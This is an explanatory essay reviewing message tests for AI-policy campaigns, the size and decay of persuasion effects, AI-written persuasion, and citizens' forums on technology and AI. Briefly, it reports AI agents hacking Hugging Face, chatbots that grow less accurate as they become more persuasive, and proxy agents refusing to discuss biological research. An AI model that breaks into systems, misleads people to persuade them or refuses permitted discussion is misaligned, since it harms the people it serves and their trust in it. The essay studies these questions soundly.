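Campaigners for new AI rules and companies that oppose those rules both have to decide what to tell the public, and several groups have tested which messages work. Nearly all the tests recorded what people said within minutes of reading a message, and some of the organisers had a stake in the results. The tests mostly measured whether people became more favourable or more worried, and hardly ever whether they became better informed or less divided.

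### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues advise leading with harms close to people's lives, and cite a test of 18 short messages in support. The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public more engaged with AI's risks, ran the test in October 2025 with the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and Blue State, a campaign agency. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each of the 1,063 American participants saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction scored lowest.

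Forced choices are good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate highly. But without a control group that saw no messages, they can't show that any message changed anyone's mind. Even the top-ranked message may have had little effect, and the lowest-ranked may have had a large one. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did have a control group, and they found that extinction headlines raised concern about extinction.

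The focus groups held alongside the test also weaken the case for leading with jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children may be safer for a campaign, since their scores also varied least from one message to the next.

### Fear and hope

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford, funded by Lightspeed Grants. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group that received no message and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

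In Roniger's experiment, the fearful article had the largest effect on both people's sense of AI risk and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Nine percent of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between their effects could be due to chance. An automated summary on the forum where she posted her results overstates them by crediting hope with greater support for regulation.

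Campaigners therefore have some reason to frighten people if they want a pause, but much less if they want a regulator. Roniger's analysis suggests that support for regulation also depended on whether readers thought regulation would work. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others. It is unclear whether the article left them better informed, because nobody knows how large the danger is.

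Roniger used only one article for each emotion, so something else in the articles could explain the differences. She acknowledged that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she found it hard to make solid recommendations from this study alone.

### Arguments with and without a reply

The research group AI Impacts ran a more informal poll, which Katja Grace wrote up in September 2024 and called "small and scrappy". AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read an argument that AI is dangerous, and then estimated the chance again.

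In the first round, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change. The organisers later removed the counterarguments. In the main round, with 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them. If the arguments had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 17. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

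The comparison is rough because each round had different participants, who were not randomly assigned. It still suggests that tests of unopposed messages exaggerate a campaign's effect, since real opponents answer back. Anyone who wants an informed public should prefer that people hear the counterarguments, whichever way opinion moves, even though a campaigner who wants people to worry will see them as a failure.

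AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. It was the third worst of the 11 arguments at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Ratings of how compelling a message is may therefore be a poor measure of whether it persuades people, and the Seismic test relied on such ratings.

### Appeals to experts

The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll. The argument was that experts see a substantial chance, such as 5 percent, of human extinction. Participants' first estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11, so a reader of the post about the poll suggested that some people moved toward the experts' lower figure. If so, learning what experts think made them less worried.

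Appeals to experts have worked better in other fields. According to the *gateway belief model*, which psychologists developed mainly for climate change, people who learn that scientists agree on something revise their own beliefs and then become more willing to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI. In two experiments with preregistered hypotheses, messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially useful AI.

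This result is more useful for promoting AI than for restricting it. The method also requires a real consensus. Scientists may agree that AI can help detect disease, but their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ enormously, so a message claiming that they agree on that risk would misinform people even if it persuaded them.

### The Hugging Face story

In July and August 2026, the message-testing company Engagious played scripts about AI to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants showed their reactions by turning a dial as they listened. The company's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that moves from current harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to emerging ones, then to future catastrophes, and finally to specific rules.

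In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with the story of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched.

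Most participants had not heard of the incident before, which may be why it hardly moved the national polls. This is a simpler explanation than that people already expected AI to escape control.

Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. The Hugging Face story may therefore explain only part of the improvement. The summary lists no sponsor, number of participants or scores. Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI and found its arguments weak, which could mean that the industry's case is weak or only that the script was poor.

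The most useful result for campaigners was that people in the first round supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation". Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### The tests side by side

Bingaman and colleagues' *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) showed a nationally representative sample of Americans one sentence about either AI's promise or its dangers, including the end of humanity. Adding pictures, some of menacing film robots, made no difference.

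| Test | Participants | Who ran it | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Seismic Foundation and partners | Which messages were most compelling | Jobs first, extinction last, no control group |
| Roniger | 1,200 Americans | Oxford student with a grant | Risk, regulation and a pause | "Extremely high" risk: 2% with no article, 9% after the fearful one |
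| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | AI Impacts | Chance of catastrophe | Up 1.3 points without counterarguments, mostly down with them |
| Bingaman and colleagues | National American sample | University researchers | Support for developing AI | 58% with no message, 59% after the hopeful one, 55% after the alarming one |
| Engagious | Focus groups, number not given | Engagious, sponsor not named | Reactions to a script | "Sizable" effect, no figure |

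None of these tests measured whether people understood AI better. The FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on how to present social issues, tried to measure this in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It asked 250 people questions about AI before and after they read a definition of AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and they did better afterwards.

The evidence of learning is weak, since everyone read some version of the definition and one question almost repeated it. The definition also barely covers systems that can carry out a cyberattack, so people could answer the questions correctly and still know little about the AI of 2026.

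The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to move away from stories about inevitable harm, whereas Engagious recommends opening with harms. These recommendations may suit different aims, because FrameWorks wants people to see that designers can make AI less biased, while Engagious uses its script to call for rules. FrameWorks also ran its survey experiments on 7,867 Americans between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots.

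### How large an effect is normal, and how fast it fades

Most political messages have very little effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, tested 49 campaign advertisements on about 34,000 Americans and found that an advertisement changed people's intended vote by less than one percentage point on average. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits and leaflets, and estimated that its average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero.

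Messages can change opinion more on subjects where people have no party or candidate to defend. In a May 2024 experiment on about 3,000 Americans, a roughly 400-word article on AI's dangers made people's expectations of AI more negative by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and an article on its benefits made them more positive by 0.4. Support for federal regulation changed much less. The article on dangers raised it by 0.2 points, and the article on benefits had no clear effect.

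Opinions often drift back after a message changes them. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that about half the effect of an opinion article was gone after ten days, but most of the rest lasted a month. The effects of television advertisements may fade faster. When Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised the timing of a Texas governor's advertisements, most of the effect vanished within about a week.

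Bingaman's alarming sentence shifted opinion by about three points, so that is a reasonable guess for the effect of a good message on AI. Suppose a million people will vote on a local AI measure and 480,000 support it. A campaign shows a video that raises support by three points among those who watch it, and half the effect fades before the vote.

| | Everyone watches | 400,000 people watch |
|---|---|---|
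| Supporters before the video | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Supporters the next day | 510,000 | 492,000 |
| Supporters on voting day | 495,000 | 486,000 |

If everyone watched the message, a poll the next day would show the measure winning with 51 percent, but it would lose the vote with 49.5 percent. If only 400,000 people watched, the campaign would gain 6,000 votes in the end. This assumes that the other side says nothing. Campaigns can reduce the loss of support by advertising just before the vote or by repeating the message, which favours the side with the most money.

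Small effects are also hard to measure. For a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, researchers need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a three-point shift. If half of that shift fades, they need about 17,400 per group to detect the remaining 1.5 points. Roniger had about 300 per group. Small tests can detect large effects, but when they show no difference between two messages, a difference big enough to matter in a close vote may still exist.

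### Messages from machines

AI can now write messages that change opinion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages that an OpenAI model had written in favour of four policies, including research on geoengineering. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

That is far above the normal effect, and the design probably explains part of it. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which few people had firm views. They also surveyed the same people before and after reading, without a control group that read nothing. Kahan's team had avoided this design because people may change their answers just to seem open-minded. The researchers did not contact people again, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasted.

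One experiment tested whether people resist a message when they know that a machine wrote it. Some participants read that the author was an AI model, others that it was a human expert, and others nothing about the author. The label made no significant difference to how persuasive the message was. Labeling AI-written material therefore probably doesn't protect people against persuasion, though lawmakers may have other good reasons to want labels.

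Conversation seems to persuade people more than a short message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with a model was 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than reading a short message from it, and between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that trained a chatbot to win support for a policy could therefore succeed and leave the public worse informed.

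People dislike the idea of political campaigns contacting them through chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. In both countries, people judged contact from a chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human, and saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, but did not consistently say they would be less willing to take part.

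This is consistent with the finding on labels, because a voter may object to a campaign's chatbot in principle and still be persuaded once she talks to it. But voters can close the window, whereas participants in the other experiments had agreed to read or chat. Campaigns would therefore reach a smaller share of people than the experiments did, and would lose some of the voters' trust.

### Saying and doing

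Almost every figure above comes from survey answers. Roniger's fearful and hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information about AI's risks, but nobody checked whether they did. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a video experiment registered for June 2026, goes further by recording whether participants sign up for training in new skills, which is a real choice, though a personal one.

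Questions about voting come closer to politics, but they measure what people say they would do rather than how they vote. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against overriding state AI laws. They described candidates whose party and position on AI varied randomly, and asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for them. Supporting companies' liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties.

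Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching votes "with a grain of salt". Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock showed in *Asking about Attitude Change* (2021) that people are poor at judging how information changes their own views. Someone who already dislikes a candidate may say that his new position makes her less likely to vote for him, even though she would never have voted for him anyway.

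Toscano and Stone also asked people about quotations without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. These results show which statements people already like, not whether hearing the Pope's would change anyone's vote.

Local ballot measures offer a better test. Before a vote on data centres, a campaign could send leaflets to a random half of the precincts and compare the official results with those in the other half. The campaign would learn whether the leaflets changed votes and how much of their effect remained on election day.

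### Whether such campaigns are legitimate

Supporters of these campaigns can point out that someone always shapes weak opinions, and that if campaigners stay silent, companies will do it. People who know little about AI take their views from headlines, advertisements and the wording of polls. In the AI Policy Institute's question about data centres, changing the alternative on offer moved support far more than most messages do. Trippenbach and colleagues add that raising AI's salience gives the public a say on a subject that lobbyists and officials would otherwise settle among themselves.

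Critics can reply that message tests select messages that change opinion, which may not be the ones that are true or important. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They accept that the story of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may make people think such deaths are more common than they are, but they still recommend such stories to raise AI's salience, "regardless of how common they may be". Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, and relying on a known error of judgement fits that description even if every story is true.

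Trippenbach and colleagues also face a charge of bait and switch. They want campaigns to lead with jobs and children partly because the resulting rules might also limit catastrophic risks, which interest most people less. They have a fair answer, since independent audits and safety tests would serve both purposes, and they published their strategy for anyone to read. Their answer on the availability heuristic is weaker. A campaign could tell the story and also say how rare such cases are, though this would make the story less persuasive.

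Another objection is that a group that pays to move opinion and then tells senators the public demands a law is citing its own work as evidence. Politicians do the same when they persuade voters and then claim a mandate, but that hardly excuses it. A senator could address this by ignoring polls taken during a campaign and looking at those taken several months after it ends, when much of the advertisements' effect will have faded.

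Concealment, as in Eisenhower's promotion of the peaceful atom, is harder to defend. A campaigner can ask whether a message would still work if the audience knew who paid for it, why they chose it and what they left out. However, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people in both countries judged openly persuasive contact less acceptable than contact meant to inform, and trusted the organisation behind it less. A campaign that disguises persuasion as information avoids that reaction, which is a good reason to require every campaign to disclose its purpose and funders.

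## What happens when citizens deliberate

Deliberative forums give ordinary citizens time to hear both sides of an issue, while most campaign messages take a minute to read and include no opposing argument. Universities, governments and companies have run such forums on nanotechnology and AI, partly to learn whether informed people's preferences differ from poll results.

### How a forum works

The best-known design is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes how organisers survey a representative random sample of the population on policy proposals and give everyone briefing materials that set out both sides. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the original survey again.

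Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies follow much the same steps as deliberative polls, but participants usually end by writing recommendations together. Officials learn more about people's reasons from a written report than from a questionnaire. Writing together also puts more pressure on a lone dissenter, who has to object in front of the others instead of answering in private, as in a deliberative poll.

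Selection by lot is never perfectly random, because people can decline, and those who accept are probably more interested in politics than those who don't. Participants' opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to the forum. Careful organisers therefore survey a control group, whose members answer the same questions at the same times without deliberating. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three events on a Stanford platform where software moderates online rooms of 5 to 12 people. One had no control group, so nobody can tell how much its participants' opinions would have changed anyway.

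### The case for considered opinion

The argument for following considered opinion is that people's first opinions of an unfamiliar technology partly reflect the pollster's wording. A representative sample given time and balanced information shows what the whole public would think under the same conditions, and a government that wants to respect the public should prefer that. Rose (2026), who works at IBM, a company that sells AI, adds a practical reason in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. Most Americans want action on AI but disagree about what should come first and whom to trust with it, and a poll on "more regulation" settles neither question.

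The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the rest of the public has not deliberated. Voters who accept a panel's verdict are deferring to people they did not choose, for reasons they may not have heard. A government that follows the panel could also lose the next election because voters still hold their original opinions.

Small panels are also imprecise. A random panel of 150 has a margin of error of about eight points on a yes-or-no question. Organisers choose the question, the briefing and the experts, and a slanted briefing can do more damage than a slanted poll question because participants spend days with it. Some participants also talk more than others, and Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, cite a long line of critics who argue that discussion favours people who already have status and confidence.

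### NanoJury UK

In the summer of 2005, a citizens' jury in West Yorkshire considered nanotechnology. Its sponsors included a Cambridge nanotechnology centre, Greenpeace and the *Guardian*. Organisers selected the jurors at random, according to openDemocracy. The process took 12 weeks, according to IIED. The jurors spent the first six on a topic they chose, young people and exclusion, and the rest on nanotechnology. One witness, from the ETC Group, argued for a moratorium.

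The jury made 20 recommendations. The four jurors who presented them in London stressed medicines available to everyone on the National Health Service, support for technologies that bring jobs, plainer language from scientists, and clear labels on products containing manufactured nanoparticles (Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*). They also said they had not become more negative as they learned more, according to NanoJury UK (2005), a report of the event. That claim rests on the word of four enthusiastic jurors, and nobody measured the whole jury's opinions before and after.

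The physicist Richard Jones, who took part and writes the blog Soft Machines, thought the facilitators had "immense power". The lead facilitator conceded that he did not always keep his strong political views out of the process. Jones wrote a resignation letter but never sent it. Yet the verdict pleased the government and disappointed Greenpeace, whose representative noticed that the recommendations did not mention a moratorium. The facilitator's politics therefore did not decide the result, even if they influenced the jury. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon concluded that scientists and businesses need not fear that public engagement will only bring out worries about risk.

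A government representative promised to pass the jury's recommendations to the officials who coordinated nanotechnology policy, but said such exercises "will not by themselves directly determine policy". People at the launch also found that no part of government thought it was responsible for the jury's broader questions, such as how to direct research money. In *Democratic technologies*, Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007) reviewed six British projects of this kind and found it hard to connect them to decisions. They recommended that institutions reply formally to each exercise, explaining what they would not take forward and why.

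### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The 2003 nanotechnology act in the United States called for public input. In April 2005, 13 residents of Madison, Wisconsin, met over three Sundays to discuss nanotechnology (Madison Area Citizen Consensus Conference, 2005). In March 2008, 74 people at six universities considered whether and how to use nanotechnology, together with biology, computing and brain science, to enhance human abilities (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008).

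Participants read a 61-page briefing and met for a weekend. They then joined nine two-hour online sessions with people from the other sites, and experts took part in some of these sessions. Participants at each site then met for a second weekend to write a report that all of them could accept. Each participant received $500.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
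| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about them | 98% | 98% |
| No opinion on whether risks or benefits are greater | 55% | 3% |
| Think the benefits are greater | 23% | 46% |
| Think the risks are greater | 6% | 28% |
| Average correct answers to six factual questions | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The first row seems to contradict the row showing that belief in greater benefits doubled, probably because one question let people say they had no opinion, and more than half did so before the forum. Once they had formed opinions, those who saw more benefit still outnumbered those who saw more risk, but the ratio had fallen from nearly four to one to less than two to one. Support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale.

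With only 74 people, a fall of 16 points means about 12 changed their answer. There was no control group, so news during the month or the experience of answering twice could explain some of the smaller changes, but could hardly explain the near disappearance of "no opinion". The panel was also less representative than its organisers had hoped, with 9 percent Republicans compared with 27 percent in the country.

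The briefing may also have affected the result. It included fictional scenes that scientists had checked for technical plausibility, such as a chip streaming information into a sleeping person's brain and a company tracking people through the DNA in sewage. Participants ended up opposing every enhancement they were asked about except implants that detect disease early. A briefing that described only medical devices might have left them more favourable to enhancement.

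All six groups wanted better regulation and more public information, and five wanted research to put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people. About 90 percent of participants said their group's report reflected their own preferences. Hamlett and colleagues took this as evidence that nobody had given in to group pressure, but it is only partial evidence, because people who have just agreed to a report are unlikely to disown it. Still, the result suggests that participants could agree on recommendations while their views of the risks grew further apart.

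*The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* states that the forum had no formal link to policymakers' decisions. Participants may have sensed this, since by the end they felt less confident that their opinions could affect politics, even though they felt more competent to discuss such issues.

### Forums on AI in 2025 and 2026

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience ended in November 2026. Its roughly 150 members, selected at random from all 27 EU countries, met three times and made 23 recommendations (The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*). AI was one of many topics, alongside social media and education. The European Commission says the proposals will inform its work, but that does not commit it to adopting them. Britain used deliberative research more narrowly, as one source of evidence for a commission on regulating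 medical AI. The UK government's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* published the findings in June 2026, with results from polls and an open call for evidence.

Stanford's events are better designed to measure changes of opinion. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). On a yes-or-no question, a gap between participants and controls afterwards could be due to chance if it was less than about nine points nationally or about 18 points in Colorado. The poll is therefore much better evidence about national opinion than about opinion in Colorado.

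The same month, Colorado's governor brought together a working group to rewrite that law. The group met in private, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The group's proposal, not the Stanford poll, became the basis of the narrower law that replaced the original in 2026 (Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026)).

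In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, such as by making a purchase. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. The report describes these views but not how much they changed. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project, and participants discussed how companies should develop and deploy agents, which is a more comfortable question for those companies than whether they should. Outside groups did check the briefing for balance.

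An earlier forum for Meta, on chatbots, had 1,545 participants, according to *Science and Technology* from Stanford's CDDRL. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that opinions changed substantially. People who had used AI and people who had not generally moved toward each other. For example, non-users had started out much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive.

This fits earlier research on deliberative polls. *DeliberationBench* summarises that research as showing that deliberation can reduce division on complex policy questions, but not on issues that mainly signal which side a person is on. Voters' views on AI still mostly don't signal which side they are on, so a forum held now has a better chance of bringing Republicans and Democrats together than one held after the parties have taken opposite positions.

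### A nuclear decision by panel

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in 2017 after promising to stop building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. He instead left the decision to a deliberative poll of 471 citizens. They recommended finishing the reactors, and the government followed their recommendation, breaking the president's promise.

At the start, 36 percent of the panel were undecided, and after a three-day session only 3 percent were. Yet among those who took a side, the share in favour of finishing the reactors hardly changed, from 57.0 percent before they received any information to 59.2 percent at the end, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). An ordinary poll that ignored the undecided would have given the same answer. The panel's main contribution was probably to make the decision acceptable, since a president who reversed himself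 because of an ordinary poll would have looked weak.

The Korean panel mattered because the government had agreed beforehand to respect its verdict. Few governments make that commitment, and they often make little use of ordinary public comments either. *Lost in Translation* (2025) studied how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI and found that much of what citizens said never made it into policy.

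Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a randomly selected council of 100 Americans train for three months and then choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. The council would choose from drafts by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Whoever writes the drafts and the council's training materials would therefore have considerable influence over the result.

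### Whether experts should decide

Some people think technical matters should be left to experts, because 74 people with a 61-page briefing are poorly equipped to answer a factual question such as whether a nanoparticle damages lungs. Supporters of deliberation reply that a diverse group can outperform a smaller group of experts, but Anthis and colleagues cite work suggesting that this advantage shrinks as problems become larger and more complex.

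Most decisions about technology, however, also involve value judgments that expertise in toxicology does not settle, such as how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it and who should benefit. As Gavelin and colleagues recount, a US National Research Council study had already argued that every stage of risk analysis should combine scientific analysis with public deliberation.

Participants in the 2008 forum mostly kept to questions of value. They asked for fair access to enhancements and for patients to come before healthy customers, and did not try to settle disputes about toxicity. After deliberating, 96 percent thought most scientists were confident that the benefits would exceed the risks, slightly more than before, but participants had become less certain themselves that they would. They may have accepted the scientists' estimate of the risks but objected to who would bear them,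 or they may have underrated the scientists. The questionnaire can't distinguish the two explanations.

Experts have the strongest claim to decide a question when it is factual and they agree on the answer. They disagree enormously about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so handing them the decision would mean making a political choice about which experts to trust.

### Forums on military uses

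None of these forums was about military uses. In 2008, three of the six groups worried that enhancement technologies might reach terrorists or have unexpected military applications, but this was one of many concerns. Military uses got little attention partly because of who sponsored the forums, since companies ask about their products and health regulators ask about medicine.

The closest substitute for deliberation is the University of Maryland's 2025 survey on an autonomous weapons treaty, whose respondents read both sides' arguments but did not discuss them. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extended the question to 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In nearly all of them, about two-thirds or more of Republicans and of Democrats supported a treaty banning weapons that can fire without a direct human command.

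Secrecy would limit a citizens' forum on military technology but need not prevent it. Citizens can't assess a classified targeting system, but they can discuss whether a soldier should have to approve each strike, and retired officers could argue both sides.

### AI agents that speak for people

Forums are small because people have limited time. In November 2026 Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could take part in people's place. Each agent interviewed a person about a topic, then joined a text discussion with other people's agents. The agents used aliases and sent one message each per round. After each round, another AI system revised a draft policy. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data,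 and paying people for their data.

The researchers recruited 746 Americans online, and each tried three methods in random order. Participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves in a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They thought being represented by an agent was about as fair as taking part themselves.

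Accuracy was tested only by people's own judgement. They generally felt that their agent represented them accurately and had not said things they wouldn't have said. Some disagreed, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". These judgements are useful, but a polite, fluent agent might please people while conceding points they would have defended. A stricter test would have people answer each message before seeing their agent's reply, and then compare the two.

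Some agents also had more influence than others. In a further experiment, AI played both the agents and the people they represented. The final budget was on average 75 percent similar to what each simulated person wanted, compared with 69 percent for budgets from groups in which that person had no agent. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of five raised the similarity by more than three points, and telling it to be as uncooperative as possible raised it by about three. If these two effects are additive, knowing how to instruct an agent matters about as much as having one. Eighty percent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

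The method also leaves out much of what makes deliberation useful. Participants never met one another, and no expert answered their questions. Their own preferred budgets changed by about 14 points after their agents' discussion, but the policy was already finished by then. The agents had argued for the opinions people held at the start, which deliberation is supposed to improve. Some of the change may also be ordinary inconsistency, since the study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion in between.

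AI agents may also refuse to discuss dual-use subjects. The topics included biological research and cybersecurity but nothing about armed forces. The researchers had to drop 53 of 6,000 deliberations among agents because the models refused to discuss biological research. That is under 1 percent, but a citizen whose agent refuses to discuss bioweapons has no say on them.

Replacing people altogether with simulated participants works worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built simulated participants from the survey records of the Korean panel and had them debate the same reactors. The simulated panels ended with between 31 and 49 percent in favour of finishing the reactors, compared with 59 percent of the real panel, so a government relying on any simulated panel would have cancelled them.

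### Deliberation and messages compared

Deliberation is far too expensive a way to persuade the public. At the $500 each participant received in 2008, paying a million voters would cost $500 million, about four times what the two main AI super PAC networks spent on the 2026 elections. Staff, experts and software would add to the cost. Online tools help less than one might expect. A €1 million British trial of AI-assisted deliberation on social care attracted over 1,200 people in its first area, but only 41 took part in the full discussion (Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*).

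Forums also reach few people besides their participants. Jones found only one article about NanoJury UK in the national newspapers, in the *Guardian*, which had sponsored the jury. He suspected that a more hostile verdict would have attracted more coverage.

Deliberation probably affects participants for longer than a persuasive message does, since a message loses about half its effect within days or weeks. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a weekend to discuss issues such as immigration and healthcare. Nearly a year later, the participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote. But the weekend was a much stronger experience than an advertisement, and the issues were familiar. Hamlett and colleagues surveyed their nanotechnology panel only at the beginning and end of the month, so nobody knows how long its new opinions lasted.

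Oregon has combined the two methods. Since 2010, panels of about two dozen randomly selected voters have studied some of the state's ballot measures for several days and written a one-page statement on each, which the state prints in the pamphlet it mails to every voter. John Gastil and other researchers found that reading the statement improved voters' knowledge of the measure. A county about to vote on a data centre could also convene a panel and mail its statement to voters.
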